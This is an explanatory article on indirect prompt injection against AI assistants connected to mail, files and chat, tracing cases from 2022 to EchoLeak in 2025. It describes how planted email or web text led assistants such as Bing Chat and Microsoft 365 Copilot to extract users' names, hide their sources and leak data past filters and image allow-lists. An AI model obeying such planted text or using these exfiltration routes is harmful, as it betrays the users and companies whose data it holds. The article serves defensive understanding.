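# How one misleading message can spread through AI agents connected to company systems without anyone clicking

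## How a connected AI assistant works and why text can steer it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An outsider puts instructions into something the model will later read, such as an email, a web form or a calendar entry, and the model acts on them as though they came from its user. If the model can only write replies, the harm usually ends with a bad reply. But companies now connect these models to mail, shared files, customer records, chat and code. An outsider can then get the model to move data or take actions in those systems without any employee doing anything unusual.

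A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot open a mailbox on its own. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that carries out the actions specified in its output. Chu (2026) adds in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an agent keeps track of earlier steps and pursues a goal through a sequence of actions.

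### One ordinary request

Suppose an account manager asks the company's assistant to summarize where things stand with a customer before an afternoon call, and to post the summary in the sales team's chat channel. The software around the model combines this request with other text: the company's standing rules for the assistant, a list of the tools it may use, and material that looks relevant. All the text the model gets at one moment is called the context, and the automatic fetching of relevant material is called retrieval. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, retrieval draws on emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations, according to United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

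The fetched emails do not mention when the customer's contract runs out, so the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool (here the customer database) and the record to retrieve. Ordinary software, not the model, reads the tool call, runs the query and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then predicts again from the whole context. This loop may repeat several times before the model writes the final tool call, which posts the summary to the chat channel.

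Each link between the assistant and another system is called a connector. Without a common standard, developers have to build a connector for every pairing of assistant and system. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in late 2024. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. An MCP server is a program that offers one system's data or functions to an assistant. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers by December 2025. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the standard, and Anthropic was handing it over to a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Adding one more system to an assistant now takes little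 work.

The database returns the record because the assistant is using the account manager's permissions, which allow access to it. These delegated permissions make the assistant useful, and they also set the limit of what it can do once someone has misled it.

One of the retrieved emails came from the customer, and the account manager may never have opened it. The assistant is working as intended so far, since a summary of a customer relationship would be of little use without the customer's own messages. But its context now contains text written outside the company, alongside the company's rules and the employee's request.

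### Rules, request and email in one stream

A language model is much worse than a person at keeping track of where an instruction came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the model receives its rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and any retrieved material as one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers divide the sequence with labels that mark each part as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The model should use text with the tool label as information and never follow it as instructions. But the labels, too, are only input that the model uses to predict the next token.

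Model makers therefore train their models to respect the labels. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. A retrieved email arrives as tool output, so it ranks lowest. OpenAI generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break a higher-ranked instruction, and rewarded the model for following the higher-ranked one. After this training, a small model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91 on a test of conflicts between user and developer messages, but stayed at 0.86 on a test of conflicts between system and developer messages. OpenAI also reports better resistance to instructions planted in tool output, with a substantial gain on an internal test that uses a fixed set of attacks.

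A score of 0.91 shows a strong tendency, but it is too low for a security barrier. Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading because databases have a real cure. A developer can send the command and the outsider's input separately, and the database engine will then never treat the input as a command. The engine can enforce this because it distinguishes instructions from data. A language model has no such distinction, "only ever 'next token'", and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

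Ye and colleagues found evidence that models identify the role of a piece of text mostly by how it sounds, even though its label should settle the matter. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. They used the same text under different labels for training, so the probes could learn only from the labels. The researchers then put text that read like a user's message under the tool label. In three of the models they tested, the probes still put the probability that this was user text at 79% to 88%, compared with 88% to nearly 100% under the correct label.

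Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instruction) rose from 2% where the probes showed least confusion to 70% where they showed most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues could measure the confusion before the model began its reply. A model that scores well on tests may be ignoring planted instructions because it registers the text as tool output, in which case it should ignore new wordings too, or because the text resembles attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar attack may get through. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on resemblance. If they are right, a better score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

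To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, researchers have to test whether it follows real instructions as well as whether it ignores those in the data, because a model that ignored every instruction would be safe but useless. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into a model's architecture, tests both with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the model has to rely on where the instruction appears, which models track badly.

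### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and covers two kinds of attack with different victims. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to get it to break its own rules. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model through the content it reads, and compares this to phishing. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate wins its approval by hiding a line addressed to the model in their CV.

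Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that an attacker may need to control only a single page, document or search result that the agent is likely to read. An assistant connected to a mailbox is even easier to reach, because anyone who knows the address can send it a message.

### What "zero-click" covers

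Security companies call an attack zero-click when the victim doesn't have to click, approve or do anything else unusual. The label is fair, but it covers both cases in which nobody does anything and cases in which an employee unknowingly sets off the attack by making an ordinary request. It helps to distinguish these cases from each other and from attacks that need one click.

Some agents start by themselves. Microsoft (2024) introduced such agents in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, with the example of one that reacts to an incoming email by looking up the sender and their earlier messages, then starting a suitable chain of actions. Microsoft's training course *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* teaches customers to build a trigger that fires whenever a new email reaches a monitored inbox. The trigger then sends the event to the agent as a message. Microsoft's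 *Event trigger overview* explains that this message can contain both the details of the event and the author's instructions for handling it, so an outsider's words and the company's instructions may reach the agent in the same message.

The overview also states that agents act only on their author's design and instructions. Given what Ye and colleagues found, that is better read as a statement of intent. It holds more firmly for the choice of actions, since the agent can select only from those its author has defined. The permissions are less reassuring because event triggers run on the author's credentials. Microsoft's *Add event triggers* tells builders that the agent performs all its actions "as you", and Microsoft warns that users of the agent may reach the author's data this way. When an incoming email starts the agent, the sender is in much the same position as a user.

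Zenity, a company that sells protection for such agents, demonstrated this at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. An outsider's message triggered a customer-service agent, which sent customer records back to the outsider. The agent was badly configured and accepted messages from anonymous users, so the demonstration shows that the failure can happen, but not how common agents configured this way are.

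In the cases that made the term zero-click familiar, however, an employee does take part, unwittingly. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT when it is connected to a company Gmail account. The planted email sits in the inbox until an employee asks for something like a summary of the day's messages. The agent then reads it along with the rest and sends private details to an address the attacker controls. EchoLeak, the best-known case, also depended on a user's question, in this case to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that the attackers had to make Copilot likely to retrieve their email when a user asked something innocuous. If these two prominent cases are a guide, most attacks called zero-click seem to work this way.

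Because the assistant acts on a request, employees can slightly reduce the risk by wording theirs carefully. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to deal with overnight email, and the agent shares the user's bank statements with a stranger. It advises making specific requests, because a broad one, such as asking the agent to review the mail and do whatever is needed, leaves more room for planted text to mislead the model. This advice is sensible, but it can't do much for someone who asks for an inbox summary, since that request is already narrow and harmless.

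SearchLeak, a one-click attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, required the victim to follow a link. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a single click was enough to expose emails, meeting details and files through Copilot's company-wide search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. The link put the attacker's instruction where the user's own query normally goes. A careful employee could have hesitated before clicking, but a link to a Microsoft site would have given little reason to do so.

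Official severity scores handle these distinctions unevenly. The usual scale runs from 0 to 10 and depends partly on whether anyone other than the attacker must take part. *User Interaction*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists the current choices as none, passive and active. Passive means limited, involuntary involvement, which fits the employee who asks for a summary. An older version, used to score both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, offered only none or required. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of EchoLeak's public record, shows a score of 9.3 with user interaction marked as none. Read strictly, that entry is doubtful, since a user did have to ask Copilot something. Marking user interaction as required would have lowered the score to 8.2.

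The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's score of 6.5 to the click it requires. The click can account for only about one point of the gap between SearchLeak's and EchoLeak's scores, so other parts of the assessment must explain the rest. The Next Web also writes that EchoLeak needed no user interaction, which matches the official entry but not Willison's account of how the attack worked.

### Counting the routes

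The risk lies in the combinations of connectors, which are easy to miss when each connector is judged separately. The calendar looks harmless, the chat channel is internal, and the customer database has its own access rules. But if an assistant can read five systems (mail, calendar, shared files, customer records and support tickets) and write to three (mail, chat and customer records), anything it reads in one of the five can end up in any of the three. That gives 5 × 3 = 15 routes from source to destination. Mail to mail is one of these routes, since an assistant can read one message and send its contents on in another.

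If the company also connects its code repository, which the assistant can both read and write, there are six sources and four destinations, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 routes. Nine of these are new: three from the repository to the old destinations, five from the old sources to the repository, and one from the repository back to itself. If the assistant already has *r* readable and *w* writable systems, a new system that is both adds *r* + *w* + 1 routes, so each such connector adds more than the last.

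This count leaves out where the planted instruction entered, which may not be where the valuable data is stored. An instruction in a support ticket can make the assistant read customer records and then email them out. Counting entry point, source and destination separately gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 paths before the code repository is added and 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 after.

Most of these paths are harmless. An instruction is unlikely to be planted in a system that no outsider can write to, and data copied into a chat channel that no outsider can read has not left the company. Exfiltration, the movement of data to where an outsider can read it, requires one agent to have access to private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Different connectors can supply the three, so someone who approves connectors one by one may never notice that one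 agent has them all. Chu argues more generally that an agent can cause harm through a combination of actions, each of which it had authority to take.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate rights that someone without those rights tricks into using them. According to Kashyap and colleagues, indirect prompt injection closely resembles this problem, and the account manager's assistant shows why. Suppose the customer's email had contained a planted instruction to look up other customers' contracts and mail them out. The database would have checked whether the account manager may read those contracts and allowed it. The mail system would have checked whether the account manager may send email. Both checks depend only on whose account is in use, so neither would have detected that the instruction came from the email rather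 than the account manager.

The damage an attacker can do through an assistant depends mainly on the assistant's permissions. The Next Web notes that in SearchLeak, the attacker could reach whatever the signed-in user could. For agents that call tools, David C suggests that designers ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because the request and the planted instruction reach it in the same stream, and it has no reliable way to determine which one carries authority. He recommends that companies reduce the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it could do, and accept that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

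## Hidden text begins to steer assistants, 2022 to 2024

On 11 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside had warned it that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because the problem resembled SQL injection. He considered it a security problem because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. He hoped that models would one day accept instructions and data separately, as databases do, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing designs.

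Many people treated prompt injection as a game. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. Ars Technica covered this in *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022). That week, Willison described the attack as a user injecting malicious input, which covers only direct injection. The damage in such cases was usually an embarrassing reply or leaked instructions. But Willison was no longer amused, and he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

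### A third party plants the text

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is the victim. They named these attacks indirect prompt injection and tried them on three kinds of software.

The first was a set of mock assistants that the researchers built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. The assistants could search, read web pages, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes, but every tool returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4. It could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, so the researchers opened pages stored on their own computers rather than planting anything in public. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

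Bing Chat followed the planted instructions. It tried to draw out the user's real name, recommended fraudulent links, gave false summaries of search results and left a chosen newspaper out of its answers. It usually kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation. It also needed little guidance. In one session the planted text gave only the general aim of persuading the user, and Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and job before working up to their name. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known attack, but it did not filter the material it retrieved, so similar text on a page got through. GitHub Copilot was harder to steer. The attack worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

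Two tests on the mock assistants anticipated later work. In one, the assistant read an email, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the planted instruction, and other assistants could then read it. Greshake and colleagues compared this to a computer worm, an idea the Morris II study developed further in 2024. In the other, the assistant saved part of the planted instruction in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which put it back under the attacker's control. The researchers also expected planted instructions to spread between cooperating agents and to mislead agents that supervise others.

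These were demonstrations, and Greshake and colleagues gave no attack success rates. They reported that the planted text was easy to write and often worked on the first attempt. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, so the danger to company data was still a prediction. They notified OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Leaks through images

In the sample conversation that Greshake and colleagues published, the attacker would have received the user's name only if the user followed a link. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found a way to extract data from Bing Chat without a click.

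Bing Chat could include images in its replies. To display an image, the browser automatically contacts the server where it is stored. The request contains the image's full address, which can include other text. If a planted instruction gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the browser sends the data there as soon as the reply appears. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how a comment or an advertisement on a web page could use this method to leak other information from the same page, along with a summary of the conversation.

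The model wrote a reply without making a tool call to send anything, and the chat window sent the data. An assistant could therefore have all three parts of the lethal trifecta even if the company had given it no tool for sending messages.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. As far as he could tell, the browser would now load images in Bing Chat only from a short list of Microsoft addresses. This restriction blocks that route for sending data out, but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. It also depends on every address on the list being safe, an assumption that EchoLeak later tested.

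In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko described a similar leak in ChatGPT, in which the user had to paste in text copied from the attacker's website. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, OpenAI received a report about image leaks on 9 April and classed it as "won't fix", while Microsoft, Anthropic and the automation company Zapier addressed the flaws Rehberger had reported to them. OpenAI did not begin to mitigate the problem until December 2023, as Willison (2023) notes in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

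According to PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Writer.com via indirect prompt injection*, the makers of the writing assistant Writer.com also rejected a report at first, replying on 5 December 2023 that they did not consider the leak a security issue. Two weeks later it no longer worked. By June 2024 Willison had also recorded the image leak in Google Bard, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat. The fix had been public for a year by then, so the flaw probably kept appearing more because teams did not know about it than because it was hard to fix.

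### The problem reaches company data

Rehberger turned next to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an email that, once a user asked Copilot about it, made Copilot search for other emails the user had not mentioned. In his demonstrations, those emails contained sales figures and login codes. Copilot then put their contents into a link that sent the data out if the user clicked it.

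Rehberger expected Copilot to be open to planted instructions, but he was surprised that an attacker could also use its search to choose which private material came into the context, without the user's approval. Microsoft closed his first, partial report in January 2024 as low severity, then opened a case in February after he demonstrated the whole attack. The attack had stopped working by early July. Microsoft did not tell him how it had fixed the flaw, though Copilot no longer seemed to display the kind of link the attack used.

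In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI risks in suppliers' products, disclosed a similar flaw in Slack AI, which answers employees' questions from their company's Slack messages. It searched the private channels an employee belonged to and all public channels, including those the employee had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with an account in the company's Slack workspace who plants an instruction in a public channel with no other members. An employee later asks Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel. Slack AI retrieves both messages into the same context and answers with a link that contains the key. If the employee clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker, who never had access to the private channel. Slack AI cites only the private channel as its source, so the citation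 doesn't lead the employee to the attacker's message.

Slack first replied that any member of a workspace can search and read its public channels, and that "This is intended behavior." The reply described the access rules correctly, since the employee was entitled to read both messages and Slack AI broke no rule by retrieving them. But the data at risk was in the private channel, and the public message could steer what Slack AI did with that data. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, concluded that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

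PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said the risk arose only under "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* treats it as an insider attack, since the attacker needed an account and the victim had to click. That fairly described what PromptArmor had tested, but on 14 August Slack AI had also begun to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider's document could have the same effect once an employee uploaded it, but had not tested this.

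### Bargury at Black Hat

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer and a former Microsoft security architect, had presented his work on Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat conference earlier that month. Much of the press coverage focused on a tool that used Copilot to imitate an employee's writing style and send convincing fraudulent emails to everyone the employee knew. The tool worked only if the attacker had already broken into the employee's account, which Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) calls an important caveat.

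Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations, three starting from a compromised account and three from outside. Only the outside attacks are relevant to indirect prompt injection. In one, an employee asked Copilot for a business partner's bank details, and Copilot gave the attacker's account number, taken from an email the attacker had sent. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, explains that the employee might then pay the attacker. Copilot's answer still cited the company's genuine files, so checking the list of sources would not have exposed the fraud. Because the attack did not require data to leave the company, a defence that only blocks exfiltration would have missed it. A second demonstration led employees to a fraudulent website.

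In the third, a request to summarize an email led Copilot to look for sensitive data and send it out through a Bing search. A web search sends words out as well as bringing information in, though companies tend to think of it only as a way to read. Greshake and colleagues had already warned that tools for reading could carry data to an attacker. A company listing the routes through its assistant should therefore also count any tool that contacts an outside server as a destination.

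Phillip Misner, who led Microsoft's response to AI incidents, said that abusing AI after a break-in carries risks similar to those of other techniques used at that stage, and that ordinary monitoring helps against them. His point applies to the demonstrations that began with a stolen account, but not to those that began with an email. Bargury, who was working with Microsoft on fixes and praised its efforts, told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that his team had found ten security mechanisms scanning Copilot's inputs, its outputs and many of the steps between. The demonstrations worked despite these mechanisms, though Lazzaro notes that they were proofs of concept and not evidence that criminals were using Copilot in these ways.

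### The first defences

The simplest defence was to tell the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Rehberger called this the "begging defense" in his talk *HITCON CMT Indirect Prompt Injections 2023 v1.0* (2023). He also listed filters, checks by a second model and tighter permissions, and warned that a deterministic solution might never exist. By spring 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had made three proposals that went further.

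In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to make untrusted text look different to the model, each combined with a warning in the model's rules. The first marks the beginning and end of the text, the second inserts a mark throughout it, and the third converts all of it into a code that the model has to decode. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was summarizing, attacks initially succeeded 50% to 60% of the time, and a warning alone barely changed that. Marks at both ends cut the rate by about half. Marks throughout cut it to about 3%, but the rate was still 8% when the task was answering questions. Encoding worked best, with rates of 0% for summarizing and 1.8% for answering questions, but it made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for stronger models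 such as GPT-4.

The test was easy in that all 1,000 documents contained variations of one simple attack, which asked the model to reply with a single keyword, and nobody adapted the attack to the defence. Hines and colleagues advised against marks at the start and end of the text, because an attacker who learned the marks could imitate them. For other kinds of marks, they suggested choosing new ones at random each time. With *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>, so five characters from a set of 20 give one chance in 3.2 million. This makes the mark hard to forge, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

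Hines and colleagues compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the voices. Callers learned to imitate the tones and make free long-distance calls, and the lasting solution was to move the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. Hines and colleagues acknowledged that they did not clearly understand why their method of marking outside text helped. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later suggested that the marks work mainly by breaking up the words of the planted instruction, so that the model is less likely to recognize it as one. If so, the model may have learned little about where the text came from.

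The second proposal was a classifier, a separate program that inspects text before the assistant's model acts on it. Microsoft announced one called Prompt Shields on 28 March 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). It looks for signs of instructions in both the user's message and retrieved material, so it covers the gap that Greshake and colleagues had found in Bing Chat's filter. Microsoft called Prompt Shields a "robust defense" when it made the product generally available.

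The main objection predated the product. In September 2022, Willison had relayed an example in which the planted text misled both the model and a second model meant to detect the attack. Greshake and colleagues described a related dilemma, in which a detector too simple to follow instructions may miss a disguised one, but a detector capable of recognizing it may also obey it.

OpenAI tried to change the model itself. The training on ranked instructions that it reported in 2026 goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues used examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model learned to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen the instruction if it conflicted with them. The rule for web pages was stricter, and the model was to ignore every instruction it found there.

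Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The second result suggested that the model had learned the ranking as a general rule. One of these tests planted instructions in the output of tools that the training had not covered, which were tools other than web browsing. But the model that generated those instructions had also generated attacks for the training, so their style may not have been new. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether any language model could become robust enough for high-stakes work as an agent.

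Developers could add the first two defences to existing products, the third reduced general ability only slightly, and the measured improvements were large. But an attacker with an email address can try more than once. If each message had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 messages would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often.

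Microsoft kept spotlighting and Prompt Shields but stopped relying on them alone. Microsoft (2025) lists them alongside user consent and deterministic blocking of known ways to move data out. The blocking does not depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft now advises organizations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it.

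## One email and Microsoft 365 Copilot, January to June 2025

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. Aim Labs, the research department of the Israeli startup Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the two companies made it public on 11 June. Neither company knew of anyone using it maliciously.

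Researchers had already misled Copilot with an email and leaked data from chatbots through images that load automatically. Microsoft had since built safeguards against both techniques, but Aim Labs got past them one after another.

### Discovery and repair

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that he and his colleagues spent about three months learning how Copilot worked internally. According to Gruss, Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found related problems in May, and Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing. He thought five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this (counting only to the fix in May, it was about four). He said it took so long partly because the problem was new, so it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain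 it to them.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study. Reddy and Gujral, who worked at George Washington University, used public information and did not reproduce the attack, but some web pages confuse them with the discoverers. In its advisory, Microsoft acknowledges one of its own engineers, Estevam Arantes, alongside Aim Labs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists Arantes's online handle first. That entry also includes advice to update Copilot to the May version, although Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had nothing to install.

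### From the inbox to an outside server

Only a company's own employees can use its Copilot. The attacker in this case had no account at the company and could only send email to an employee who used Copilot at least occasionally.

The email contained only text, so ordinary mail security had no malicious attachment to catch. Microsoft's first specific safeguard was a classifier meant to stop planted instructions before they reached the model. It let the email through because the text read like a normal request from one person to another. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of realistic training examples, and adds that such text is inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect. Business mail is full of instructions to people, so a classifier that stopped every instruction would also stop much of the mail that employees want Copilot to read.

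Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and retrieval brought the email into the context. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's retrieval works, so Ravia reasons from the common method, in which software converts each passage and each question into a list of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs made its email relevant to many everyday workplace subjects. Copilot retrieved it for questions on several of them, though Ravia does not report how often this worked. Copilot's access rules allowed this because employees may read their own mail, and no safeguard separated the outsider's message from the internal documents retrieved with it.

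The model then treated the email as an instruction. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Ravia points out that the model's skill at following complicated, loosely worded requests helped the attacker as much as it helped employees. The planted instruction left the choice of data to the model, so the attacker did not need to know what the company had. Anything in the context could leak, including the earlier conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organization, though this is less than the employee's whole mailbox. Goldman describes the email as making Copilot dig into internal files, which goes further than Ravia's account.

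Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim Labs used its answer to get the data out of the company. Microsoft had anticipated this and removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common notation, which the chat window still displayed. The employee would have had to click such a link. However, the filter had the same gap for images, which a browser requests as soon as the answer appears, without a click.

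As a further safeguard, Microsoft had given the browser a list of sites it could load images from, known as a content security policy, so a request to the attacker's own server would have failed. The list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every site under a domain. Aim Labs looked for a service on a permitted site that would contact an outside server on request. It first found one in SharePoint, but that route required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. It then found one in Microsoft Teams that required no action from the employee. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes a Microsoft employee explaining that Teams uses this service to fetch outside images for link previews.

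The service was working normally. The browser checked that it was contacting Microsoft, as the policy required, and Microsoft's server then requested the attacker's web address, which contained the data. The policy did not apply to that second request because the browser did not make it.

The employee would have had little chance of noticing. Copilot normally cites its sources, but instructions in the email made Copilot omit the email from its citations. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the victim would have seen at most a broken image or link.

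### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an instruction from an untrusted source makes a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the email came from outside the company and should not have affected what Copilot did with internal documents. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to fetch data for it, which is another instance of the confused deputy problem.

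Ravia hopes that a new term, narrower than "prompt injection", will help engineers design specific defences. Programmers, for example, have long used "buffer overflow" for a broad class of flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Naming one type, the stack overflow, helped engineers design a specific defence that stops most such attacks.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary with the same title as Ravia's report, Willison (2025) doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name. He sees EchoLeak as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta. He thinks it has the usual cause, which is that models cannot take the source of a text into account.

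Willison is right about the cause. The term could still be useful for describing what a defence should enforce, but the rule is harder to apply than it sounds. An employee may well ask Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's internal price list. The model would then be relating outside text to internal data at the employee's request. A defence would have to allow the comparison while preventing text in the offer from controlling where the price list is sent. Aim also had a commercial interest in the distinction, since it was selling a safeguard built on it.

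The word "scope" has also caused some confusion. Copilot was authorized to read all the leaked data on the employee's behalf, but not to send it to the attacker. Goldman, however, explains the term as a model exposing data beyond what it is authorized to handle.

### The severity score

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical. GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces the full record, also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both organisations used version 3.1 of a scoring system owned by the non-profit FIRST, whose specification defines the eight components of a score.

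| Component | Microsoft | NIST | What Microsoft's choice means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | An attacker who knows the flaw can expect repeated success |
| Privileges required | None | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | None | None | Nobody but the attacker has to take part |
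| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | The harm extends to data that another system controls |
| Confidentiality | High | High | The loss of private data is total or directly serious |
| Integrity | Low | None | The attacker can alter data, but only to a limited extent |
| Availability | None | None | The service keeps running |
| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** | |

The first four components measure how easy the attack is, and both assessors scored that part 3.9. They differed on the harm, which Microsoft put at 4.7 and NIST at 3.6. When the scope is unchanged, the formula adds the two parts, so NIST's score is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When the scope changes, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up, so Microsoft's score is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or 9.3. The choice about scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores, and the choice about integrity accounts for the other 0.7.

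Scope in this system is unrelated to Ravia's term, though the two raise a similar question. Microsoft treated Copilot and the systems that held the leaked data as having separate access controls. That seems reasonable, because the mailbox and file store have their own access rules and the flaw was in neither. NIST's choice is defensible if the data is seen as already inside Copilot when it leaked. On integrity, Microsoft's "low" fits better than Ravia's claim of a "complete compromise". The attacker could shape one answer and hide its source, but everything Ravia describes is a loss of secrecy.

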